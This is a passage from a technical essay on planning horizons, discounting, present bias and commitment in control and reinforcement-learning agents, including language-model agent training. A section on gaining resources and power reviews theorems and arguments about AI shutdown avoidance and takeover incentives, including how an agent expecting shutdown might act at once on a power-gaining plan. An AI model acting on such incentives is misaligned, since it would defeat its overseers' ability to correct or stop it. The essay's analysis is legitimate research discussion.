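| LePlanner, scored at the end of the plan | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, scored at the goal's own offset | 94% | 88% |
| CEM, a search over many random plans | 34% | 90% |

CEM, the cross-entropy method, shows an even larger gap, but Bansal and colleagues diagnosed the cause only for their own controller.

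#### Why more time did not help

To see where repeated replanning leads, Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the distances before and after each replan:

D_{n+1} = c D_n + b.

Each replan leaves a fraction c of the old distance to the goal and adds a constant b, so the distance settles at D* = b/(1−c). The original controller had c = 0.579 and b = 0.041, so D* was about 0.097. The corrected one had c = 0.392 and b = 0.024, which gives about 0.039. According to this fit, the original controller had settled short of the goal rather than still approaching it slowly. This is consistent with the controller's success rate, which stayed near 50% whether it had 50, 100 or 200 actions.

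The constant b matters as much as the moving deadline. With c = 0.579 and b = 0, ten replans would shrink the starting distance of 0.491 to about 0.002. The moving deadline therefore slows the approach, but something else must stop it short of the target, perhaps small errors in the plans. The fit describes average behaviour in the world model's internal units, which Bansal and colleagues did not convert into pixels. They therefore inferred from the success rates that the original controller settled outside the target zone.

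#### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

Before changing the objective, the researchers ruled out six other explanations for the gap. Three were the success measure, the scaling of past actions and the limit on the number of actions. The gap also appeared with each of three random seeds. Success rates were 52%, 64% and 42% when replanning after each block, and 88%, 90% and 86% when running the full plan. The plans' largest movements were in the first block, not in later ones. A separate test using the simulation's true state gave a similar gap, 43.3% against 90.0%, so errors in the world model were not the cause.

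Further tests suggest that the deadline caused the failures. The original objective also included a "path loss". Removing it, so that only the final distance counted, lowered success with frequent replanning to 18%, so the path loss had been partly offsetting the problem. Scoring distance at the goal's own offset fixed the problem with or without the extra reward for staying at the goal. Removing a penalty for unusual actions raised their share from 19% to 65% but did not affect success.

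Each success rate in this comparison comes from 50 episodes, so one episode changes the rate by two percentage points. Bansal and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences below about eight points. The difference between 94% and 88% is too small to show that replanning helps the corrected controller, but the original gap of 36 points is large. The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from the best pair of results among eleven sets of episodes, according to its appendix. Across all eleven, the corrected controller averaged 94.5% with frequent replanning and 87.5% without. The diagnosis is based on a single simulated task.

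### An exact terminal value

A planner can keep a short window and still account for what lies beyond it by adding a terminal value. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

r_k + γ r_{k+1} + … + γ^{H−1} r_{k+H−1} + γ^H V(s_{k+H}),

where V(s_{k+H}) estimates the value of everything after the planner reaches the state at the end of the window. If V is the true value V* of acting optimally from that state, replanning at every step is harmless. The proof has three steps and holds for any window length, provided rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

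The best plan from a state s consists of H steps followed by optimal behaviour. The planner's objective gives that plan its full value, so the highest score of any H-step plan is V*(s).

Second, let a be the first action of the plan the planner chooses, and s′ the next state. The rest of the plan and its terminal value together cannot be worth more than V*(s′). The immediate reward plus γ times the expected V*(s′) is therefore at least V*(s). It also cannot exceed V*(s), the best possible value, so the two are equal and a is optimal.

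Third, the planner repeats this at every state it reaches. After n steps, V*(s) equals the expected discounted reward collected so far plus γ^n times the expected V* of the current state. The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the planner's total expected discounted reward equals V*(s).

The terminal value restores the weights that the window cut off, from γ^H onward. The planner still restarts its weights at every step, but they are exponential again. With γ = 0.95 and a 31-day window, the 110 dollars is still just outside the window on day 0, but the terminal value includes it, so the planner intends to wait from the start and later does.

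The proof fails at γ = 1 because the last term need not shrink. In the stopping task without discounting, the agent can earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1, so the exact terminal value of continuing is 1. A planner that uses this value always waits, and again earns nothing.

### When the terminal value is wrong

An inexact terminal value can still protect a planner if it never promises too much. Suppose that in every state some action gives an immediate reward plus discounted terminal value at least as high as the terminal value of that state. After its first action, the planner could keep the rest of its old plan and add such an action at the end. The extended plan would be worth at least what the old plan promised for those steps, and the planner switches only to something at least as good. If J(s) is the value of the best plan at s, then on average

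J(s_0) ≤ r_0 + γ J(s_1) ≤ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² J(s_2) ≤ …

With γ below 1, the final term again shrinks to zero, so the planner earns at least what its first plan promised.

If rewards are never negative, a terminal value of zero meets this condition. A plain window with exponential weights therefore has a guarantee that a flat window lacks. In the stopping task, a two-step planner with weights of 1 and 0.9 starts with a plan worth 0.6. It postpones once more than it planned, stops at the third chance and earns a discounted reward of 0.608. The values of the flat planner's plans also rise, from 2/3 to 3/4 to 4/5, but without discounting it can postpone stopping forever and never collect a reward.

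The guarantee still allows a lot of short-sightedness. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a planner with an H-step window and no terminal value can fall short of the best possible return by up to γ^H/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, where the maximum possible return is 100, this bound is about 53 with a window of 64 steps and about 0.7 with a window of 500.

#### A general error bound

Learned values may be too high in some states and too low in others. Suppose the terminal value is never wrong by more than ε. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) cites a standard result, from a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, that an agent looking one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). The result extends to longer windows because planning H steps ahead is the same as planning one step ahead after improving the value estimate with H−1 rounds of the Bellman equation. Each round shrinks the largest error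 by a factor of γ. A planner that replans at every step therefore loses at most

2γ^H ε/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 198 with a one-step window, 105 with 64 steps and 1.3 with 500.

The paper itself gives a smaller bound, 2γ^H ε/(1−γ^H), for a planner that carries out only its first action. That bound is correct for a planner that runs all H steps before replanning, but replanning at every step can break it. For example, suppose a robot is waiting outside a corridor that leads to a room. Each step of waiting costs 1.6, and moving costs nothing. The true value of every location is 0, because the robot can enter at once and pay nothing. Its learned values are 0 for the starting place, +1 for the corridor and −1 for the room, so ε = 1. With γ = 0.9 and a two-step window, it compares three plans:

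| Plan | Cost of waiting | Discounted terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now and reach the room | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Wait one step, then enter the corridor | −1.60 | +0.81 | −0.79 |
| Wait two steps | −3.04 | 0 | −3.04 |

The robot plans to wait one step and then enter. After each step it is in the same situation, so it keeps waiting. The discounted cost adds up to 16, almost twice the paper's limit of 8.5 and just under the correct limit of 16.2. If the robot ran both steps of its plan before replanning, it would incur a cost of 1.6 only once. A terminal value can therefore cause endless postponement as well as prevent it. Here, the cause is the corridor's value of +1, which the robot can never collect.

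#### Errors in the model

A longer window reduces the effect of a wrong terminal value but relies more on the model, so a window of moderate length is often best. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound that combines errors in the terminal value, errors in the model and the planner's failure to find the best plan. In the version in *TD-M(PC)^2* (2025), each predicted reward contributes a model error in proportion to how many steps ahead it lies. Both bounds divide by 1−γ^H, so a planner that replans at every step needs the weaker limit here too. In one PushT example from Bansal and colleagues, the world model's prediction error rose from 0.009 in the first block to 0.074 in the fifth. Replanning after every block uses only the most reliable part of each prediction.

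### Planners that learn their terminal values

In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid lying on the floor had to stand up. The planner looked 64 steps ahead, or about half a second. With a short window and no terminal value, the humanoid could quickly sit up, which earned some reward, but the planner could not find the longer series of movements needed to stand. When the planner also learned a terminal value from experience, the humanoid stood up consistently.

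The learned value and the planning window both contributed. The humanoid still raised itself when the researchers removed all rewards inside the window and left only the terminal value, so that value contained useful information about the task. But the planner performed poorly when it used the value with almost no lookahead. The planner had an accurate model of the humanoid's body, so these results do not show how well the method copes with model errors.

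MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, searches a tree of possible actions in a learned model and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the states where the search stops. TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, plans only a few steps in a learned model and adds a learned estimate of the later rewards. Both programs move their planning window forward at every step, but their objective approximates exponentially discounted reward over the whole future. To the extent that their value estimates are accurate, their short search depth does not make them abandon plans.

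The terminal value must also use the same discount factor as the window. Suppose a planner uses γ = 0.95 for a ten-step window but a terminal value that an earlier agent learned with γ = 0.9. On day 0, the choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31 lies beyond the window, so the planner relies on the terminal value and prefers the 100. On day 21, the day between the two payments falls inside the window, where the planner discounts less steeply, so it switches to the 110. Either discount factor would give consistent choices by itself, but the combined discount curve is not exponential, and restarting it at each step makes the planner's preference shift to the later reward.

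### Long windows without a terminal value

Many industrial controllers have no terminal value, because a suitable one can be hard to design. Control theorists have shown that a long enough planning window can make up for this in tasks where the controller has to bring a system to a resting state, such as a target temperature, and is penalized at every step until it gets there.

Köhler and colleagues describe the main condition. There must be a constant B such that, from any state and for any window length, the lowest total cost of a plan is at most B times the lowest possible cost of the current step. For example, if the controller can cut its cost by 10% at each step, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the first cost, so B = 10.

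The limit B applies however long the window is, so a plan for a long window must spend most of its time near the resting state, where an extra step costs little. After carrying out its first action, the controller can therefore continue along a similar path for one more step without adding much cost. If C(x) is the cost of the best plan from state x, then with a long enough window

C(x_{t+1}) ≤ C(x_t) − α × (the cost paid at step t),

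where α is a number between 0 and 1. Adding up these inequalities shows that the total cost the controller actually pays is at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost. With α = 0.8, replanning with a limited view adds at most 25%. As the window grows, α approaches 1.

Successive proofs have reduced the window length needed for this guarantee from about B² to 2B log B and then to B log B, where log is the natural logarithm. For B = 10, these are 100, 46 and 23 steps. The last figure is the best that this method of proof can give from the condition alone, but a particular system may need less. In an example from *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011), a controller with a three-step window quickly reaches its target even though the inequality fails for some starting states. The guarantee held when Pannek and Worthmann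 checked progress over every two steps instead of every step. They also report that carrying out several planned actions before replanning can improve the guaranteed performance, up to a point. However, the controller then responds more slowly to disturbances.

The guarantee does not mean that each extra step of lookahead helps. Köhler and colleagues cite systems, including simple arrangements of weights and springs, in which a longer window makes a stable controller unstable. The theory does not cover the stopping task, because waiting in that task carries no penalty.

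#### A machine that never starts

The theory also needs changes when the best behaviour is a repeating cycle. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, discuss an example that can be pictured as an idle machine. Each idle step has a cost of 1, as does the step in which the machine starts. Once running, the machine alternates between costs of 0 and 1.5, so its long-term average is 0.75 per step, lower than if it stayed idle.

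With a three-step window, starting the machine now has a total cost of 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Idling for one step and then starting has a total cost of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the window ends just before the step that adds 1.5. The controller idles, faces the same choice at the next step, and idles again. Waiting also lowers the total by 0.5 in every longer window with an odd number of steps, so the machine never starts, even with a window of 1,001 steps. If the number of steps is even, the controller starts the machine at once.

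Schwenkel and colleagues solve this by reducing the weights linearly to zero across the window. For three steps, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Starting now has a weighted cost of 1.5 and waiting has one of 1.67, so the controller starts. They prove that, under standard conditions, the long-run average cost approaches the best possible average as the window grows. They avoid exponential weights because the sum of those weights stays bounded however long the window is, so a large one-off cost of reaching the best cycle could outweigh the reductions in cost at all later steps.

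The tapered weights are not time-consistent in general, but they reduce the effect of where the window ends. Tapering also helps in the stopping task, where a planner with a ten-step taper of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on stops at the third chance instead of waiting forever.

The shape of the taper matters too. *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the weights fall only at every second step, in time with the machine's cycle, the machine again never starts. In another test system, a straight taper needed a window of at least 11 steps to reach the best performance. Keeping full weight for the first half of the window and tapering only the second half reduced the minimum to 7 steps.

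For systems with a resting state, *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) increases rather than decreases the weights at the end of the window. It multiplies the costs of the last few steps by a factor λ. If λ is at least 1/α, the heavier tail works like a terminal value, and the total cost is at most λ times the lowest possible cost. In the paper's example, the smallest suitable λ is 1.31, which limits the extra cost to 31%. Larger values of λ extend the guarantee to more starting states but weaken the limit on cost.

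Putting a large weight on the end of the plan works here because the objective also penalizes every earlier step, so the planner cannot keep postponing its arrival without increasing the total penalty. LePlanner's original objective put nearly all its weight on the end of the plan, so arriving late added almost nothing to the total.

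## Foresight, commitment and the completion of long projects

A quasi-hyperbolic agent can put off a project forever while judging every day that the project is worth doing. Unlike a receding-horizon planner, it waits because the next step has a negative reward, which the agent weights more heavily if it acts today than if it acts tomorrow.

### A two-day project

Suppose a project takes two consecutive days of work, each with a reward of −6, and gives a reward of 20 on the day after. The agent gives half weight to everything later than today (β = 0.5) and does not discount otherwise. It can start on any day, but it loses the final reward if it doesn't do the second day's work on the day after it starts.

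| Option, judged today | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Start today | −6 + 0.5 × (−6 + 20) | +1 |
| Start tomorrow | 0.5 × (−6 − 6 + 20) | +4 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 |

A naive agent plans to start tomorrow. The next day, it restarts its discount weights, faces the same choice and postpones again, so it never earns the reward, which exceeds the costs by 8. An anchored agent would still give day 1 a weight of 0.5 when that day arrived, so it would gain nothing by changing its plan.

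A larger reward does not stop the agent from postponing the project. If the reward were 200, starting today would be worth 91 and starting tomorrow 94. The gap is still 3, because waiting a day halves the weight of the first day's penalty of 6. The agent starts only if a day's delay brings an immediate penalty of more than 3, or if it has no later chance to start. With the original reward, starting on the last possible day is worth +1 and not starting is worth 0, so the agent starts.

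Once the agent has started, it finishes, because the second day's work is then worth −6 + 0.5 × 20 = +4. But if it could postpone that work without penalty, finishing a day later would be worth +7, so the agent would stall halfway.

### Projects as paths through a graph

Kleinberg and Oren study such problems with a general model that represents a task as a graph, whose nodes are stages of progress and whose edges are actions with costs. At each node, a naive agent finds the lowest-cost route to the goal, counting the next edge's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It follows one edge, then recalculates from the new node.

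The model covers abandonment as well as delay. Suppose a task has two steps, with costs of 1 and 4, the reward is 7, and β is 0.5. At the start, the perceived cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the perceived reward is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the agent begins. At the second step, the cost of 4 is immediate and exceeds the perceived reward of 3.5. The agent gives up, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward.

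In a longer example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 units, which she perceives as 8.

| Week | Plan she prefers | Perceived cost | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One project in week 2 and one in week 3 | 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5 | No project |
| 2 | Both projects in week 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 | No project |
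| 3 | Both projects now | 9 | Drops the course |

In week 2, keeping to her original plan would have had a perceived cost of 6, slightly more than doing everything in week 3. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, she can no longer leave everything until week 3. She then does one project in week 2 and the other in week 3, at perceived costs of 6 and 4, and passes. A time-consistent student could never gain from losing an option in this way.

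Removing options can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. Kleinberg and Oren construct a graph in which a naive agent reaches the goal only because it is attracted by a route that it later rejects. They compare this to someone who takes up the violin only in the hope of becoming a concert performer, finds that this would take too much work, and ends up playing for pleasure.

Dividing the work differently can also help. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person can do the next step or quit, but cannot postpone it. For a task with a cost of 15 and a reward of 20, a quarter finish if it is a single step, and half finish if the designer splits it into a step costing 5 and then one costing 10. With the best division into k steps, nobody quits partway, and the share who finish is (1 − cost/reward)^(1/k), which is about 71% for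 four steps.

Delay can greatly increase the effort a naive agent needs to finish a task. Suppose finishing takes 1 unit of effort today, each step of delay multiplies that by 1.9, and waiting takes no effort. With β = 0.5, finishing at the next step always seems slightly easier, at 0.95 times the present effort. If the agent has to finish after ten delays, it needs 613 units instead of 1. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever the wasted effort grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph contains a large version of this pattern, with a long series of stages that each offer a route to the goal. The assumption of a constant β also matters. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes later work in which β varies randomly from step to step, and for some distributions the worst-case ratio of the agent's effort to the minimum stays constant.

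### What foresight changes

Suppose the two-day project now carries a penalty of 2.5 for each day the agent has not started. Starting today is still worth +1. Starting tomorrow is worth −2.5 + 4 = +1.5, and starting in two days is worth −2.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5 + 8) = +0.25.

The naive agent always expects to start tomorrow, so it postpones every day. After four days it has lost 10 units of reward, more than the project would have earned. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts whether it will start tomorrow. It waits if it will and starts today if it won't, so it delays the project by at most a day.

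In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) extend the graph model to sophisticated, present-biased agents. They prove that if such an agent has to reach the goal, its total cost is at most 1/β times the minimum, however large the graph. With β = 0.5, it is at most double the minimum. If the agent can quit, it never starts a project that it will later abandon.

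This guarantee depends on accurate self-knowledge. An agent that underestimates its present bias, even slightly, can waste an exponentially large amount. If it overestimates its bias, there is still a limit on how much it wastes, though a looser one. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their present bias.

Foresight can also make a larger reward counterproductive. In one of their examples, the first step costs 3. The agent can then finish at a cost of 3, or take a free step and finish at a cost of 5. With β = 0.5, it behaves as follows:

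- For a reward of 9, the agent would refuse the final cost of 5, because the reward is worth only 4.5 to it at that point. It therefore expects to take the cheaper route, perceives a total cost of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and is just willing to start.
- For a reward of 10, it would accept the cost of 5, so it would choose the free step when the time came. Foreseeing this, it perceives a total cost of 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 against a reward of 5, and does not start.
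- For a reward of 11, it starts again, but takes the more expensive route.

When an agent only has to wait for a reward, one with foresight can do worse than a naive one. Suppose the agent can sell an asset on any one of five dates, at successive prices of 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03.

| Agent with β = 0.5 | Date of sale | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4 | 6.86 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1 |
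| Without present bias | 5 | 13.03 |

On date 4, selling for 6.86 beats half of 13.03. The sophisticated agent knows this on date 3, so it compares 3.61 with half of 6.86 and would sell then. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so it sells on date 1 for 1. The naive agent keeps expecting to hold the asset until the end, and this mistake leads it to wait and earn more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent's share can be exponentially small.

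Economists have found a similar tendency in models of saving. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews this work and notes that sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents save less than exponential ones.

### The agent as a series of players

Lattimore and Hutter describe a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one for each date. Each player chooses only that date's action, but judges the whole future by its own discount weights. The players' choices form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player could do better in any situation by changing only its own action.

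In a task with a final date, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first player gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 on date 1, which it values at 8, or take 1 and leave the next decision to the second player. The second player can take 3 on date 2, or 1 on date 2 and 3 on date 3. The first player would prefer the slower option, which would give it a total of 9. But the second player gives dates 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1, so it would take the 3 on date 2, leaving the first player with a total of 5. The first player therefore takes the 4 on date 1.

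Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists in endless tasks, provided that the remaining reward eventually becomes negligible under each player's discount weights. They cut the task off at later and later times, solve each shortened version, and show that some of these solutions converge to an equilibrium of the full task.

The two-day project with free delay fails that condition, and it has no equilibrium. If any later player were certain to start, today's player would wait, because waiting would be worth 4 rather than 1. If no later player would start, today's player would start. Some player would therefore have to be the last one willing to start, but the next player would face the same choice and start too. There is still no equilibrium if players can choose at random.

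The daily charge of 2.5 restores an equilibrium, but not a unique one, because the players can either start on even days and wait on odd ones or do the reverse. Lattimore and Hutter find the same ambiguity in the stopping task with a two-step window, where the foresighted agent collects either 1/2 or 2/3 and the naive agent collects nothing. They consider this ambiguity another reason to give agents consistent discounting in the first place.

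If the agent's rule cannot depend on the date, the agent can follow neither pattern. In the project with the daily charge, it must start with probability 5/7 each day, which makes it indifferent between starting and waiting. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, point out that an equilibrium without random choices may not exist even when the task has finitely many states.

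#### Computing an equilibrium

In one example from *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, the first player has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay where it is, and one with 0.8 would leave for a delayed reward. The first player instead moves to a third state where later players will stay, because it knows that its successor would leave the starting state.

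If the discount factors approach a limit other than certain borderline values, all players after some date can use the same policy. An algorithm can then work backwards from that date, but this may take a very long time. Deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every task. Finding the best policy for a constant discount factor takes only polynomial time.

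Cao and Wang study a method that repeatedly improves each player's policy against the previous round's policies and adds a small bonus for randomness. They prove that it converges quickly if the players discount the future strongly enough. With weak discounting, it can alternate forever between two policies even though there is only one equilibrium. The guarantee is therefore least useful for the patient agents that long projects require.

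### Learning a precommitted policy

Cao and Wang note that most learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting look for a precommitted policy, the best plan as judged from the first date. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proves that for quasi-hyperbolic agents this plan consists of a separate rule for the first step followed by the ordinary exponential policy. This is because every reward after the first step carries the same extra factor β, which does not affect how the agent ranks its later options.

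The value of taking action a first in state s is

Q_β(s, a) = (1−β) r(s, a) + β Q_γ(s, a),

where Q_γ is the ordinary exponential value. An agent can therefore learn Q_γ by standard Q-learning and compute Q_β alongside it. Eshwar proves that both estimates converge when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

Eshwar tested the method on a small stock-control problem with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. A shop can hold two items, buys them for 5, sells them for 9 and pays 2 for each item left unsold at the end of a day. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Under the learned plan, a shop that starts with no stock orders one item on the first day and restocks to two on every later day, which matches the exact solution.

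The same learned values can also produce a naive agent. If the program used Q_β every day, it would treat each day as the first and never stock more than one item. This alone would reduce its average profit to 2.8 a day, compared with 3.8 for an agent that switches to Q_γ after the first day.

### Why an agent might bind or change itself

A sophisticated agent has reason to restrict its later choices if it can do so without giving up too much reward. This suggests that foresighted agents will tend to make themselves consistent, but whether one does so depends on what it foresees, what commitment devices it has and when using them would reduce its reward.

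A naive agent sees no need for commitment. In the two-day project with free delay, it expects to start tomorrow anyway, so it would give up nothing for a contract that forced it to. If a sophisticated agent expects to keep postponing, it values the contract at 4 and its next best option, starting today, at 1, so it would give up as much as 3 today for the contract.

The timing of the payment matters as much as its size. If the contract costs 2 on signing, signing today is worth 4 − 2 = 2, while signing tomorrow and starting the day after is worth 4 − 1 = 3. An agent that expects to sign tomorrow will therefore postpone the commitment, just as it would postpone the work. If the 2 is due a day after signing, both options are worth 3 and the incentive to wait disappears. Commitment is most likely when it is free, when payment comes later, or when the agent expects that it would otherwise never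 sign.

The agent also needs a commitment device that works. Kleinberg and colleagues consider giving up reward now to raise a later one, adding a shortcut, and deleting options. In the asset example, raising the last price by 0.7 makes the agent willing to hold on date 4, and therefore on every earlier date. It can pay 0.7 on date 1 and eventually receive 13.73 instead of selling at once for 1. Deleting the option to sell on date 4 would also work. Across all tasks, raising later rewards in this way can still leave an exponentially large loss, but deleting a small, well-chosen share of the options always reduces the worst-case loss to a polynomial one.

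An agent that can modify itself could change its later discounting instead of its later options. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, it would choose later weights proportional to its present ones. A quasi-hyperbolic agent would therefore give itself exponential discounting from tomorrow. A hyperbolic agent would keep its hyperbola but always measure delays from the date of the change, so self-modification does not generally lead to exponential discounting.

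The result also depends on when the agent modifies itself. With k = 0.2 and a choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31, a hyperbolic agent on day 0 would lock in its preference for the 110 dollars, and would pay up to about 0.99 dollars to do so. Self-modification prevents only future reversals, so on day 28, when the agent already prefers the 100 dollars, it would lock in that preference instead.

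### Gaining resources and power

Gaining resources or power can be a long project of the same kind. An agent accepts effort and risk at first and benefits only when it later uses what it has gained. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems would tend to pursue such projects because power is useful for almost any goal. The best-known formal results on this are theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021.

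*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes and criticizes those results. In them, a state's power is the average value an agent could achieve from it across many possible reward functions. If one state offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of reassigning rewards to states. Under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it.

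These theorems hold for every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They concern how many reward functions favour an action, not how strongly, so they do not show that an impatient agent would undertake a long project. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, for discount factors close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

All these results are for an agent that discounts exponentially at a fixed rate and acts optimally, so it carries out whatever it plans. They also apply to a precommitted quasi-hyperbolic agent after its first step, because it then follows an ordinary exponential policy. They do not apply to a naive agent that restarts its present bias every day.

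In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework, which assumes no particular discount factor, an AI system has reason to attempt a takeover only if it cares about consequences far enough ahead for the attempt to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. An assistant that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs more time. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that care about results over months or years, because many useful tasks require it, but he finds the case for much longer horizons weaker.

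He lists the ability to carry out plans as a separate condition, and plan reversals affect that ability. A naive hyperbolic agent may value rewards decades away and still fail to take the first step towards them when that step lowers its immediate reward.

Thorstad's objections concern other parts of the argument. He points out that people value money without being willing to rob a bank, and that an agent could likewise value power without seeking it however much that harmed humanity. He thinks the theorems mostly support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which matters only if the agent already has dangerous aims.

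He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour entering it, which would give designers an easy remedy. But if the states of Dreamland are too alike to count as separate options, counting options is a poor guide to whether agents will avoid shutdown.

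Finally, Thorstad argues that results about most rearranged reward functions are weak evidence about a trained agent, because training does not pick reward functions at random. This argument is reassuring only to the extent that training shapes an agent's goals well, which the theorems do not model. All of these objections would apply equally to a perfectly time-consistent agent.

#### Which plans inconsistency blocks

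Plan reversals also hinder only some kinds of plans for gaining power. The table shows how a naive agent with β = 0.5 judges several ways of gaining resources.

| Plan | Worth of acting today | Worth of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 6 on each of two days, receive 20 the day after | +1 | +4 | Postpones |
| The same project, with today as the last chance | +1 | 0 | Acts |
| Pay 12 and receive 20 on the same day | +8 | +4 | Acts |
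| A new chance every day to pay 6 and receive 14 the next day | +1 | 0 | Acts every day |

If the agent gets a new chance every day, waiting loses today's chance without improving tomorrow's, so it acts today. If it instead has a single chance that it can use on any day, acting today is still worth +1, but acting tomorrow is worth +4, so it postpones. The reward comes after the cost in both cases, so the agent stalls because it can postpone the upfront cost, not because the reward is delayed.

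An agent can avoid this problem by growing through many small investments that each bring returns soon, even if it could never complete a single large project with the same total return. It may also keep an asset that grows by itself, as the naive agent does until date 4 in the asset example. If it expects to lose an opportunity, for instance because its operators are about to shut it down, it may act at once on a project that it would otherwise postpone indefinitely.

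## The discounting built into the training of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by writing text, some of which is executed as commands, and reading the results. One task can take dozens of steps, so the weight training gives to late rewards could affect whether the agent completes long projects. Most developers do not discount rewards within a run.

### How the training works

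A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an agent task, the model writes a response, such as reasoning followed by a command. The environment executes the command and returns the result, which completes one turn. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a turn limit, and tests of the environment's final state then determine a reward of 1 or 0. The model reads the results of its commands, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens it wrote.

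An agent may receive only one reward for a very long episode. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an episode in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, can last 50 turns and exceed 20,000 tokens.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

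A_i = (R_i − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens from useless detours. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

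Some agents replace their earlier history with a summary when that history becomes too long. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Credit* that the usual training method still computes one advantage for the whole attempt and applies it to the text before and after each summary.

### A discount factor of 1

Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field. If the only reward, R, arrives at the last step T, the return from step t is

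G_t = γ^(T−t) R.

With γ = 1, the return is R at every step, so the first turn of a successful episode receives a return of 1 whether the episode lasts 5 turns or 50.

One reason not to discount is that every run ends, so the sum of rewards is finite anyway. Another is that the correctness of a response often becomes clear only when it is complete. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that later tokens must not count for less. GRPO also effectively fixes γ at 1 because it treats the whole interaction as a single action, as Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*.

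Setting γ to 1 gives up a classic guarantee that each training update will improve the agent. The guarantee applies only if the update is small enough, and Li and colleagues prove that the permitted size shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Practical methods still limit each update but choose the limit by experiment.

A discount factor of 1 combined with a turn limit is fixed-lifetime discounting, where the lifetime ends at the turn limit. The limit is counted from the start of the episode, so the objective meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

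For example, suppose an agent with a 50-turn limit can submit its work at turn 10 with an 80% chance of success, or keep checking it until turn 40 and raise the chance to 81%. Under this objective, checking is better both at the start and at turn 10. With a 30-turn limit, submitting at turn 10 is better from the start. The objective applies little or no discount to delay before the deadline and gives no weight to anything after it.

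An action that would help only in a later episode therefore earns no credit. If an agent left behind a file that helped other attempts in its group, the group's mean reward would rise and the agent's own advantage would fall. The turn limit affects learning only through its consequences, so an agent that does not know the limit can learn roughly how long runs last but cannot plan precisely for the deadline.

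### Discounting by turn

Some developers do discount, usually by turn. With γ = 0.95, a success ten turns away has a weight of 0.599, and one twenty turns away has a weight of 0.358. A ten-turn plan that works 60% of the time is therefore worth about as much as a twenty-turn plan that always works. (Some papers give the final turn a delay of zero, so the first turns of these two runs receive 0.630 and 0.377. The ratio is the same.)

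This discounting is exponential, so it is also time-consistent. It changes only how much success the agent should give up for speed.

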